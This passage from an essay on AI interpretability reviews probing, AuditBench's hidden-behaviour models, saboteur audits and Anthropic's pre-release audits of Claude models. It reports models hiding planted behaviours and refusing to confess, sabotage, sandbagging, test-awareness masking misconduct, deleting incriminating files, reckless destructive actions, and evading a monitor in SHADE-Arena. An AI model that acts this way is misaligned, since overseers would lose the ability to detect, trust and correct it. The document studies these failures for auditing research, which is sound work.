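Here $a(x)$ is the model's activations on request $x$, $f_j(x)$ is the activation of SAE feature $j$, and $S$ is a small set of $k$ features. The weights $w$ and $u_j$ come from training on labelled requests. The plain probe can use every number in the activations, so it can pick up more accidental patterns in the training data. The team therefore expected the SAE probe to cope better with unfamiliar requests.

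The test used Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and 4,046 training examples. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, text meant to trick a model into complying. The team also turned some harmful requests into harmless ones, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The final test used 3,850 requests from other collections, with new jailbreaks and new harmless variations, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capitals.

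The result was the opposite of what they had predicted. The plain probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar kinds of request and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe with a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples. A probe with about 20 features fit them and also worked on new requests of a familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar set.

The researchers suspected that their SAEs had seen too little conversation, so they trained them further on chats. This closed only about half the gap. To find out whether the SAE was losing relevant information, they also trained a plain probe on its reconstruction of the activations. For the original SAE, using the reconstruction lowered the probe's performance by only 0.0018 on familiar test requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. A team trying only to reduce average reconstruction error would probably not have noticed this difference,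 so in this case the safety task taught the researchers something about their tool.

The SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. While inspecting an early version of the probe, the team noticed that one of its best features responded to question marks. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could score well without detecting harm. The team corrected this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The plain probe also benefited from these corrections, which made the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs.

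*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a parallel study by Kantamneni and colleagues, covers many more datasets and reaches similar conclusions. SAE probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of ordinary methods did not consistently improve results. SAEs also looked useful for finding mistakes in data until the researchers got similar results with simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline.

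Smith and colleagues found their own result disheartening, but it was not enough by itself to change their direction. Other groups had reported failures when using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to make models forget information or to steer them, and the few clear successes mostly involved simple concepts or contrived settings. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority because of this combined evidence.

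### Whether it was the right task

Marks thought the team had drawn the wrong lesson. He argued in the comments that even a perfect SAE, which listed every concept in the model, might not produce probes that worked better on unfamiliar data. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts. They may not, and the result is weak evidence about whether the SAE found the right concepts.

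He proposed a test in which people read the features and decide which ones a classifier may use, as he and his colleagues had done with SHIFT. The DeepMind team selected its probe's features automatically and used the features' meanings only when cleaning the data, which was where the SAE proved useful.

Nanda answered that detecting harmful intent is a task people care about, so it counts against SAEs if plain probes can do it and SAEs can't. He would have accepted SAEs performing slightly worse, but the size of the gap suggested to him that they had failed to find the right concepts, or that harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model. He also stressed that the experiment was only one of several reasons he changed his mind.

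Marks agreed that many of these reasons were good but thought some of them should count against interpretability in general. He would treat a plain probe used only as a classifier as a non-interpretability baseline, because its user learns nothing about the model from it. If the probe outperforms interpretability tools, he would conclude that fewer tasks need interpretability than people had hoped.

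Smith and colleagues concede part of Marks's objection. They say that, in hindsight, they are a lot more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should have beaten the plain probe. The concept of harmful intent might be too complicated to build from a few features, or the features it needed might have been missing or badly learned. Better SAEs could fix only the second problem. Nanda is still right that the result matters to a developer choosing a detector, who should use the plain probe. But the experiment gives much weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help people discover a problem that nobody has labelled examples of, which is what the auditing games test.

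### AuditBench

By 2026, researchers could compare tools on many planted flaws at once. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

For each behaviour, two models learned from conversations that demonstrate it and two from invented documents that describe it. All the models were then trained not to confess. In each pair, one model learned from examples of suitable answers, and the other received stronger training that also penalised confessions. Before the training against confessing, the document-trained models confessed in about 51% of tests and the conversation-trained models in about 9%. The stronger training reduced these rates to about 2% and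 1% respectively.

The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the model it is investigating, and in most conditions it also has one extra tool. At the end, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a fairly generous standard. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

The black-box tools only prompt the model. They include prefilling the start of its answer; user sampling, in which the model writes a message as if it were the user; and text completion, in which it continues text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied prompts and collects the results for the agent. White-box tools read or change the model's activations. They include SAEs, steering, and activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about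 another model's activations.

| What the agent had in addition to chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, agents with white-box tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than agents that could only chat. This is disappointing because many people hope that interpretability will be most useful when a model won't confess. On the hardest models, no tool, including the scaffolded ones, raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

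The averages hide some cases where looking inside the model helped a great deal. One easy model was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 attempts by chatting alone, in eight with SAE features, several of which concerned AI governance and regulation, and in 14 with activation oracles. The white-box tools found real evidence, but better ways of questioning the model made them unnecessary, since scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion each succeeded in 15 attempts.

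The comparison isn't entirely even, because the scaffolded tools could adapt their prompts to a hint from the agent, whereas the SAE and activation-oracle tools always returned readings from the same 50 generic prompts. Those prompts might never activate a behaviour that appears only when the user works at Anthropic, and no white-box tool helped the agent find that behaviour. AuditBench therefore shows that these white-box tools do worse than well-developed black-box tools, but not how much of the difference comes from the prompts. A fairer test would let a second model choose the prompts for the SAE too.

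### When a working tool doesn't help the investigator

Researchers can also test an auditing tool by itself. They give its output to another model and ask whether the output contains evidence of the flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues did this too, and found that tools that pass often don't improve the agent's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Agents sometimes don't use a tool enough. In two thirds of runs where they had text completion without scaffolding, they never called it. Other tools distracted them. For example, steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, and the agents wasted effort on these false leads.

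Agents can also fail to draw the right conclusion from the right evidence. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, though one that is much easier to recognise once someone has explained it. The agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and never tried the kind of problem that would have exposed the cheating.

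The same difficulty arose in a test with no white-box tools. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and compared them with two harmless versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 conversations with each model, but its reports and average scores clearly identified only one saboteur. A human researcher, who didn't know which models were which, read the most suspicious conversations and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The auditor had flagged incriminating conversations from the other two saboteurs but left them out of its overall summary.

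That test was easy in one respect, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. The human auditor still missed some evidence. When given the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors.

So a tool that works when tested on its own may not help an investigator, and researchers are unlikely to discover this while they are still improving the tool's own metrics. This is one of the better arguments for testing early. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve. Haiku 4.5 is a small model by the standards of late 2026, and a more capable agent might have understood the clue about programming problems.

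### How realistic the planted flaws are

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones because the narrow training used to plant them changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal representations. A real flaw might be spread more widely.

The way researchers plant a flaw also strongly affects the results. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded on 51.3% of attempts with the easiest type of AuditBench model and 22.2% with the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is closer to a future model that hides its aims. White-box tools appeared to help with the easiest type and do harm with the hardest, so the conclusion from testing only one of them would have depended on which one it was.

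Some models may rarely show the flaws planted in them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 AuditBench models from a smaller version of the collection, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen did. Only seven passed, although AuditBench's own tests, which used a different method, had found that the behaviours were present. If a model rarely shows its flaw, an agent that fails to find it may not have made a mistake. The check doesn't cover the Llama models behind the main results, but it would be worth repeating on them.

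The result of an auditing game may also depend more on how readily the model reveals the planted problem than on how good the tools are. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases that researchers had planted in a set of models. Black-box audits succeeded more often on models that stated their biases more often (correlation 0.79). Models that readily reveal their biases are poor stand-ins for a model that is trying to deceive people.

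*Pando* (2026) addresses this problem with a benchmark of models that explain their decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. It compares each white-box method with a black-box method that has the same budget and the same record of the model's answers. When the explanations were faithful, black-box prompting did at least as well as every white-box method. When they were missing or false, black-box prompting did worse than gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly small changes in part of the input or computation would affect the output. Most other white-box methods failed even then. Access to the internals helped only if a method could separate the features behind the decision from everything else the model was representing.

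This result supports the usual argument for interpretability, that it should matter most when a model's own account can't be trusted, but it also shows that looking inside the model isn't enough. The results on AuditBench's hardest models suggest the same thing but are less encouraging. Even clear improvements on planted behaviours might not transfer to behaviours that arise naturally. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which also measures tools by how much they help an AI agent, calls this unclear.

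### What the tests changed

The DeepMind team moved researchers from fundamental SAE work to comparing versions of a model, studying models with planted deception and interpreting models that reason at length. This began the change of direction it announced that December. The team didn't abandon SAEs completely, but it wanted future work on them to focus on why they fail at practical tasks, and much less on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction.

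Methods from Anthropic's auditing game contributed to later audits of the company's models. The need to repeat the game led to AI investigators and then to AuditBench, which gives researchers a standard set of models for trying new tools.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with known behaviours, then trained one small set of additional weights, the adapter, that makes each model describe what it has learned. They attached the adapter to models with other flaws. On AuditBench, agents with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best white-box tool. However, the current edition of AuditBench gives 58.0% for scaffolded text completion, a black-box tool, so the adapter's lead over black-box tools may be very small.

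They also tried the adapter on models from the earlier games. With it, the replica of the 2025 model admitted to 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with two without it, but never said it was trying to please a reward model. The two British sandbagging models claimed some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers with the adapter, against 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. That difference is a useful signal where earlier methods had failed, though the researchers knew which models to look at.

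The adapter was less effective on flaws that were already in the model when the adapter's training began. In two such cases, the rate of correct descriptions fell from 22–26% to 8–10%. This matters for real audits because developers may not have a clean earlier version of the model to build an adapter from.

Text completion is the best example of why it can be a mistake to give up on a tool after its first failure. It was no better than chat without scaffolding, but it became the most successful tool in AuditBench when a second model wrote the prompts. A researcher who tested only the first version would have rejected it, even though the method was sound and agents were just using it badly.

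SAEs have been tested more often. In DeepMind's test, extra training on conversations helped but left a large gap. In AuditBench, SAEs brought little benefit on average, even after the researchers had filtered their output in several stages. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on an artificial problem whose true features were all known, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Because these failures involve different tasks and different SAEs, one bad first version is unlikely to explain them. They are strong evidence that current SAEs can't provide an accurate list of a model's concepts.

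These results are weaker evidence against using SAEs to suggest what to investigate. An SAE feature revealed the question marks in DeepMind's data, and SAE features helped agents find the model that was sceptical of AI regulation. But simpler methods can often find mistakes in data too, and black-box tools found the sceptical model more reliably. To justify further work on SAEs for auditing, researchers would need to show that people using SAEs catch flaws that people using good black-box tools miss.

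## What use on frontier models before release has shown

When a company audits a real model before release, nobody can tell the auditors which flaws they missed. They have to judge from other evidence whether a reading of the model's internals is true and whether it matters. Nanda said in February 2026 that such uses of interpretability were experimental and that no important decision depended on them. Anthropic's system cards can be used to check this claim, because the company has applied similar methods to successive models since autumn 2025.

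### Why Anthropic looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic believes its work on Sonnet 4.5 was the first audit of a frontier language model's internals before release. The researchers compared the final model with a copy saved earlier in the same training. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer and ranked its features by how much their average activation on each set of tests had risen since the earlier copy.

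The "Fake or suspicious content" feature had risen most on the staged misconduct scenarios and on research-sabotage tests. On blackmail tests, the two largest rises were in features for machine-generated text and for discussions of AI safety. Feature activations hardly changed on ordinary documents, so the model wasn't treating all text as more suspicious. For the misconduct scenarios, the researchers measured activations on the prompts alone, so the model's own remarks about being tested can't explain the rise.

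They also used a method that needs only the model's logits, the scores it gives to each possible next token:

$$z_{\text{amp}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Here $z_{\text{new}}$ and $z_{\text{old}}$ are the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and the older Claude Sonnet 4. Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives Sonnet 4.5 itself, and setting it to 1 exaggerates the changes between the two models. The exaggerated model's outputs mentioned tests more often and sooner than Sonnet 4.5's. In one scenario they included an objection that someone had designed the situation to put pressure on the model, while the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 responded as if the situation were real. Anthropic takes this as a hint that Sonnet 4.5 may recognise some tests without mentioning them.

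The researchers already knew from reading transcripts that the model's remarks about tests had become more common during training. The internal evidence gave them reason to suspect that the model also recognized tests without saying so, which they couldn't have measured by counting remarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had found that Sonnet 4.5 was not especially good at identifying tests when asked. Anthropic concluded that the ability to recognize tests was probably present early in post-training and that the model had come to give it more weight.

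### What suppressing the recognition did

The next experiments gave a more mixed picture than Google DeepMind's interpretability team suggests. In the team's account, misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests fell to 0%, the model turned out to be recognising the tests, and steering against this recognition brought misbehaviour back to roughly 8%.

The researchers tried 14 vectors, ten from SAE features and four from pairs of prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They subtracted the difference between these two sentences' activations from the model's activations at every token during a test.

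| Test | Remarked on the test, unsteered | Misbehaved, unsteered | Misbehaved, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged misconduct (100 scenarios) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% at most |
| Research sabotage (50 scenarios) | 100% | 0% | a few per cent at most |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The 8% therefore comes from the most effective vectors on one of three sets of tests. Most vectors produced misbehaviour in 1–5% of the misconduct scenarios or in none. Those scenarios also closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training, so the model had in effect been trained for the test on which it scored zero.

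Without steering, the older Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the misconduct scenarios. Anthropic points out that Sonnet 4.5's worst result with steering was lower, at 8%, but with 100 scenarios the difference could easily be chance. The research-sabotage tests are better evidence of real improvement, because Sonnet 4 misbehaved in over 40% of them. An earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 was also much easier to steer into misconduct than the final model, and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4. The later training had apparently improved the model's behaviour in ways that did not depend on recognising tests.

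Steering had more varied effects when an AI auditor acted out longer scenarios with the model. In one, Sonnet 4.5 ran a mine whose runoff was poisoning villages downstream. Without steering, it identified the scenario as a test and declined to take part. With the "Fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it kept production going after reading reports of acute poisoning. Across these audits, the steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions but did not pursue goals of its own.

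Nanda concludes from the case that ambitious reverse engineering was useless here and that subtracting the difference between two prompts worked. This is a little unfair to SAEs, since at least two vectors increased several kinds of bad behaviour in the longer audits, and one of them was an SAE feature. But another came from the fictional and real sentences above, which took almost no work to write, so the case supports his advice to try simple methods first.

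### Whether the steering itself caused the misbehaviour

The ten random directions described earlier produced no misconduct, which is Anthropic's main answer to the objection that the researchers only recorded how a broken model behaves. The random directions are a good control for the SAE features because the researchers gave both the same length, but a weaker control for the vectors from prompt pairs, whose lengths varied.

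One transcript supports this worry. Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to delete files that incriminated it. It normally refused at length without mentioning a test, but after the researchers subtracted a vector for being tested, it finished its routine tasks and deleted the files without discussion. When the model misbehaves without steering, it usually reasons aloud. Anthropic suggests that the steered model may have taken every available action without thinking about the ethics, or that the steering had damaged its reasoning.

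The vectors might also represent something besides recognition of tests. If one of them were partly a direction for ethical behaviour, subtracting it would make the model less ethical even if recognition had no effect. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct and the SAE features don't seem to represent it, but can't rule it out. A vector can pick up a concept that its prompts never mention if training has linked that concept to something they do mention, and Sonnet 4.5 was trained to behave well in scenarios much like these tests.

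The results on financial crimes count slightly against this explanation. A vector that removed the model's ethics should have caused some misconduct there too, unless those scenarios offered little temptation.

The researchers also looked for a link between test-related features and misconduct without steering the model. They collected ten responses to each of the 100 misconduct prompts. They used the earlier snapshot because the final model mentioned a test so often that too few other responses were left to analyse. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the activations of four test-related features predicted misconduct slightly better than chance. Of the evidence in the investigation, this is the closest to the model's natural behaviour, but Anthropic stresses that it is weak.

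Together, the experiments make it likely that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in some tests partly because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic suspects a fairly innocent mechanism, in which noticing a test reminds the model of its principles. Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, did not use steering, but according to Fortune (2025) it could not rule out that awareness of being tested partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

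### Claude Opus 4.5 and the fake news stories

The problem soon led Anthropic to withhold the full results of one test suite, according to a passage from its Claude Haiku 4.5 report quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The model had recognised all three of the suite's basic scenarios, and Anthropic no longer trusted them to predict behaviour in a real emergency.

For its next large model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed training data that it suspected of encouraging the model to think about tests, including anything resembling the misconduct scenarios (*System Card*, 2025). It did not penalise the model for noticing a test. This worked in part. Early in training, Opus 4.5 mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but by the end it did so about as often.

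The researchers then repeated the steering with a fixed strength:

$$a'_t = a_t - 0.25\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $a_t$ denotes the middle-layer activations at token $t$, $\bar{n}$ is their average length and $v$ is the vector being suppressed. Suppression much stronger than a quarter of $\bar{n}$ made the model's output strange. Some of the vectors came from prompts that Hua and colleagues had written for their evaluation-aware model organism. This was an improvement because they knew how their model behaved when it did not think it was being tested.

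Steering made Opus 4.5 misbehave modestly more often in the automated audits, but this time random features had a similar, though weaker, effect. On tests of deception and sycophancy, some random vectors changed the scores as much as the chosen ones did, and some of the chosen vectors improved the model's behaviour. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests mattered less for Opus 4.5 than for Sonnet 4.5, though it used somewhat different vectors and tests for the two. That may well be right, but the noisier controls are also a reason to be slightly less confident in the Sonnet 4.5 result.

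The more interesting findings came from a single transcript. An AI auditor was testing an early snapshot of Opus 4.5 and gave it fake search results, which the user could not see, about Anthropic shutting down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model ignored them and wrote a cheerful summary of recent progress in interpretability, as if that were what it had found.

The model had apparently treated the fake stories as an attack and disregarded them, as its training had taught it to do, although its answer looked like a lie to protect the company. When the researchers examined the SAE features, they found that one for prompt injection, which is text planted in a document or web page to hijack a model, was active on the stories. A feature for ignoring such text became active just before the answer. A feature for "holding back one's true thoughts" was also active. The same combination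 appeared in other training transcripts, including one in which the model silently ignored a planted instruction to write in capitals.

No one could have told from the answer alone that the model represented its silence as concealment. But the researchers also used user sampling, the AuditBench method in which the model writes the user's next message. In that message, the user said that the search results were fake and the conversation was a test. When the researchers had the model continue a written analysis of the transcript, 12 of 30 continuations raised the possibility that the answer was deceptive. Simpler methods therefore led to much the same diagnosis, as they often did with planted flaws. The SAE's advantage was that researchers could use it to search many training transcripts for the same pattern.

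A fraud and deception feature in the same SAE was harder to interpret. It became active when someone asked Opus 4.5 to play a human character, even in a harmless exercise for call-centre staff. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the activation represented the question of whether the role-play was deceptive or a judgement that it was. A lie detector based on this feature would have flagged ordinary role-play as lying.

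### A wrong answer traced through Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (February 2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 adds two tools, attribution graphs and activation oracles. Attribution graphs trace how features influence one another as the model produces an output. Anthropic made its oracle by training an early copy of Opus 4.6 to read activations and describe them in free text. For example, given the activations at the end of a line about a man grabbing a carrot, the oracle predicted that a rabbit would come next.

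The best use of these tools was in a case where Opus 4.6 misreported a program's output. The program should have returned 491, but the researchers had arranged for it to return 492, and the model told the user it had returned 491. Features related to bugs and deception were active, which raised the suspicion that the model was misleading the user on purpose.

The attribution graph suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out the answer while reading the question, before it ran anything. When the model reported the result, one mechanism copied the ending "92" from the program's output, and a stronger one copied "91" from the earlier calculation. The reported number did not appear to come from deception.

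The deception features became active after the model wrote 491. At that point, the oracle also described the assistant as about to complete a deceptive response, and user sampling produced questions such as whether the model was sure. Anthropic concludes that the model wrote 491 because of its earlier calculation, then recognised the discrepancy and interpreted its own answer as misleading.

This case is a good argument for circuit-level work, because the order of events matters and a list of active features doesn't show it. It is also the kind of case Gao had in mind when he compared interpretability to a debugger. But nobody has an independent record of why Opus 4.6 wrote 491, and the graph is a simplified account of the computation. The researchers could have tested the explanation further by changing the question so that the model couldn't work out the answer in advance. If the explanation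 is right, the model should then report 492.

Steering gave less clear results. Suppressing Opus 4.6's recognition of tests made it modestly more likely to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers, with little effect elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledges two interpretations. Opus 4.6 might be more likely to help with misuse with real users than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test might be one of the ways it detects misuse. In that case, it would also do this with real users, and the steering disabled a working defence.

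Zvi Mowshowitz responded in *Claude Opus 4.6* that it shouldn't be very difficult to find out which is true. He also noted that steering made the model mention tests less but did little to reduce its unspoken recognition of them. This is a serious limitation, because steering is meant to show what the model would do if it believed the situation was real, and a model that still recognises the test doesn't believe that.

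### The cards for 2026's later models

The methods then became routine. *White-Box Interpretability*, hugobowne's unofficial summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists SAE features such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". The researchers also estimated which features had influenced an output, which partly addresses the problem that features can be active without having any effect. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, presents its work on the model's internals as a repeat of the methods used for Mythos Preview.

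The most worrying finding is about Claude Mythos 5, which sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wants. Anthropic reports that the model's internals indicate it is aware of overstepping at the time. From behaviour alone, these actions could look like honest mistakes. If the model is aware, the remedy is probably different, because teaching it which actions are off limits won't help much. However, a feature for wrongdoing may become active simply because the text describes something wrong, as the fraud feature did during harmless role-play.

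Removing some training data in 2025 evidently didn't stop models from recognizing tests. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a commentary on Anthropic's report, notes that Opus 4.8 mentioned tests more often than Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview did. Anthropic again found significantly more such remarks in Claude Sonnet 5 than in earlier models.

### Written reasoning is a less dependable check

Developers would need interpretability less if they could read what a model was thinking. Anthropic tests this with SHADE-Arena, in which a model has to complete an ordinary task and a secret harmful one while another AI monitors it. With chain of thought switched on, Sonnet 4.5 always mentioned the secret task, while Opus 4.5 mentioned it in 74% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 26%. Opus 4.6 completed both tasks undetected 18% of the time, significantly more often than earlier models.

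The researchers had told these models to be sneaky, so the figures measure ability rather than inclination. Opus 4.6 was also caught more often than its predecessors when its chain of thought was switched off. But the ability undermines the argument that a model couldn't plan anything complicated without writing it where a monitor would see it. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor.

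A model could in principle hide information in the wording or punctuation of its reasoning. To check this, Anthropic took 11,000 solutions to maths problems from the training of Opus 4.6 and had another model paraphrase the reasoning, which should destroy any hidden code. It then trained one copy of the underlying model on the original reasoning and another on the paraphrases. The two copies did about equally well on a maths competition, so most of the useful content was probably in the plain meaning of the text, at least for maths. The experiment doesn't address the problem in SHADE-Arena, where the model leaves out the important information.

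The British institute's results show the same gap between how often a model mentions being tested and how well it can recognize a test. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in 2.3% of the institute's scenarios, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Yet when the institute asked it which of two conversations was a test, it was right 80% of the time, compared with 62% for Sonnet 4.5 and 72% for Opus 4.5. The newest model would have seemed the least aware of the three to anyone who only counted remarks. This is the best reason in the record to keep examining models' internals, even with imperfect tools.

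### Whether any release decision depended on the tools

Nanda's description fits the release decisions well. To explain how it chose the safeguards for Opus 4.5, Anthropic cites automated evaluations, trials of how much the model helps people with dangerous tasks, attempts by experts to misuse it, and assessments by outside groups. It also surveyed 18 employees who used the model heavily. The list for Opus 4.6 is similar. Neither list includes an interpretability result, which is unsurprising because the company's safety levels depended mainly on what a model could do, while probes and steering were mostly used to study what it was inclined to do.

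"Experimental" is also a fair description. In the same month as Nanda's remark, Anthropic itself wrote that it had "experimented with interpretability methods" on Opus 4.6.

Interpretability didn't decide the release of Opus 4.5, but it helped Anthropic defend the behavioural evidence behind its view of the risk. To judge how likely the model was to sabotage people's work, Anthropic relied mostly on around 1,800 automated audits. The model might have behaved well because it recognised that it was being audited. Anthropic says this did not substantially undermine its assessment, and cites its growing use of interpretability together with better evaluations. That answer would have been much weaker without the steering experiments.

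The tools have never forced an unwelcome decision, which makes it harder to say how far to rely on them. In the Opus 4.5 and 4.6 investigations, they mostly made worrying behaviour look less worrying. Investigators explained the lie about the scandal as a side effect of security training, and the false report as a mix-up between two numbers. Both explanations are plausible, but a company about to release a model has an interest in accepting such explanations. It is also unclear how bad the tools' results would have to be for Anthropic to delay a model whose behaviour looked fine.

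The clearest practical benefits were in the design of later models. The Sonnet 4.5 investigation, together with the model's own remarks, led Anthropic to remove training data and to look for more realistic tests. The company also believes that the training behind the concealment and role-play findings could have led to more concerning behaviour in later models if it had not noticed the problem. These benefits support testing early, even though the tools are not yet known to be reliable. A misleading clue about training data wastes some effort, which is much less serious than a misleading all-clear before release could be.

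Almost all of this evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that built the models. Its researchers chose the vectors and the tests, and for Sonnet 4.5 they adjusted the steering strength by trial and error to find the largest effect that left the model coherent. They have been open about these choices, but others can't repeat the experiments without the models' weights.

Outside testers had little time, and the results they contributed to the system cards concern the models' behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first copy of Opus 4.6 in late January and gave no verdict because the model talked so much about tests.

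Independent researchers have worked on similar problems with models whose internals they can access. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, that built model organisms which act differently under evaluation. That work helps to establish whether steering can work, but not whether Anthropic's steering vectors did what Anthropic thinks they did. Outside evaluators with the employee-level access that Amodei proposed in September 2026 could check this directly by choosing their own scenarios and controls before seeing any results.

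## How much is gained or lost by waiting

Claude Sonnet 4.5 has several successors. If what Anthropic's researchers learned from its internals also applies to those successors and to later, more dangerous models, they were right not to wait. How much is lost by waiting also depends on whether AI systems will soon do this research more cheaply than people can, and on whether interpretability work itself leads to dangerous models sooner.

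### What carries over to later models

Some findings have lasted. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in activation space controls whether a language model refuses a request. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* points out that, if so, removing the direction should make the model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Two years later, AI agents used the same finding to try to make Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model from 2025, harder to jailbreak. They combined safety training with edits to the model's refusal direction, according to Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. So the finding was still useful for a newer model, although the experiment doesn't show how much the edits contributed by themselves.

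A tool usually goes out of date sooner than the method for making it. Barez mentions in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* that activation oracles also work on fine-tuned variants of the model they were built for. But a new generation of models has new weights, so Anthropic had to make a new oracle for Claude Opus 4.6 from an early copy of that model. Anthropic could make it quickly because the method still worked.

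The DeepMind team likewise expects early work to matter mostly for what it teaches about methods. One example is a project by Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando, who were using SAEs to study why models make things up. They came across features that seemed to show whether the model knew anything about the person or thing in the prompt. Steering with these features made the model invent facts about things it didn't know, or answer "I don't know" to easy questions. The team thinks this result matters more as evidence that SAEs can reveal something nobody was looking for than as a discovery about hallucination.

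The strongest evidence that results won't carry over is the change in what models do. Most interpretability tools explain how a model produces one token. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, picking each one partly at random from the likely candidates and then reading it back as input. If researchers change an activation early on and run the model again, the text may be completely different, so they can't easily tell which differences their change caused. The random choices also rule out a standard shortcut, using calculus to estimate how a small change in one activation would affect the final answer. With agents, the input also includes program outputs and the contents of web pages.

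Ambitious interpretability has the same problem. Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that many pragmatic methods will definitely break at some point and their users are just hoping they last long enough. But his sparse circuits explain how a model chooses between two ways of continuing a line of code, which is much simpler than what an agent does over an afternoon.

Nobody seems to have counted how often interpretability findings still hold in the next generation of models. Researchers could get a rough figure by repeating a few dozen experiments from 2024 models on 2026 models. Without one, people on both sides of the dispute over whether to wait are relying on a handful of examples.

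### Problems that models have yet to show

Researchers can't test interpretability tools on behaviour that no model shows, however good the tools are. According to the DeepMind team, evaluation awareness before 2025 hardly went beyond a model remarking that a request to find one odd sentence in a very long document looked like a test. A researcher trying to suppress evaluation awareness in 2023 therefore had almost none to work on. By the time Anthropic tried to suppress it in Sonnet 4.5, the problem was serious enough to undermine the company's safety tests.

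The DeepMind team thinks lie detection may still be at the earlier stage. The obvious proxy task is to detect lies that models weren't trained to tell, for instance when someone asks a model whether it faked its test results. But researchers would first have to collect such cases and show that they involve deception rather than mistakes. Although the team wants more testing now, it says it would be reasonable not to study lie detection at all until researchers have better examples.

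Even if researchers wait for a problem to appear, somebody has to notice it. The same team searched transcripts from the training of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour. It found some evaluation awareness and what looked like frustration, including the line "My trust in reality is fading". The search was much less productive before the team decided what it was for.

Researchers can also study some future problems early, either with model organisms or by restricting the people who run the test. Researchers who study a superhuman AI may be unable to judge its output, so the DeepMind team suggests practising on a current model under a rule that they may not look at its output and may only show it to a weaker model. A method that works under this rule is more likely to work later than one that depends on people reading the answers. But the rule only imitates the researchers' inability to judge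 the output, since the model they practise on has no unfamiliar abilities.

### Leaving the research to AI systems

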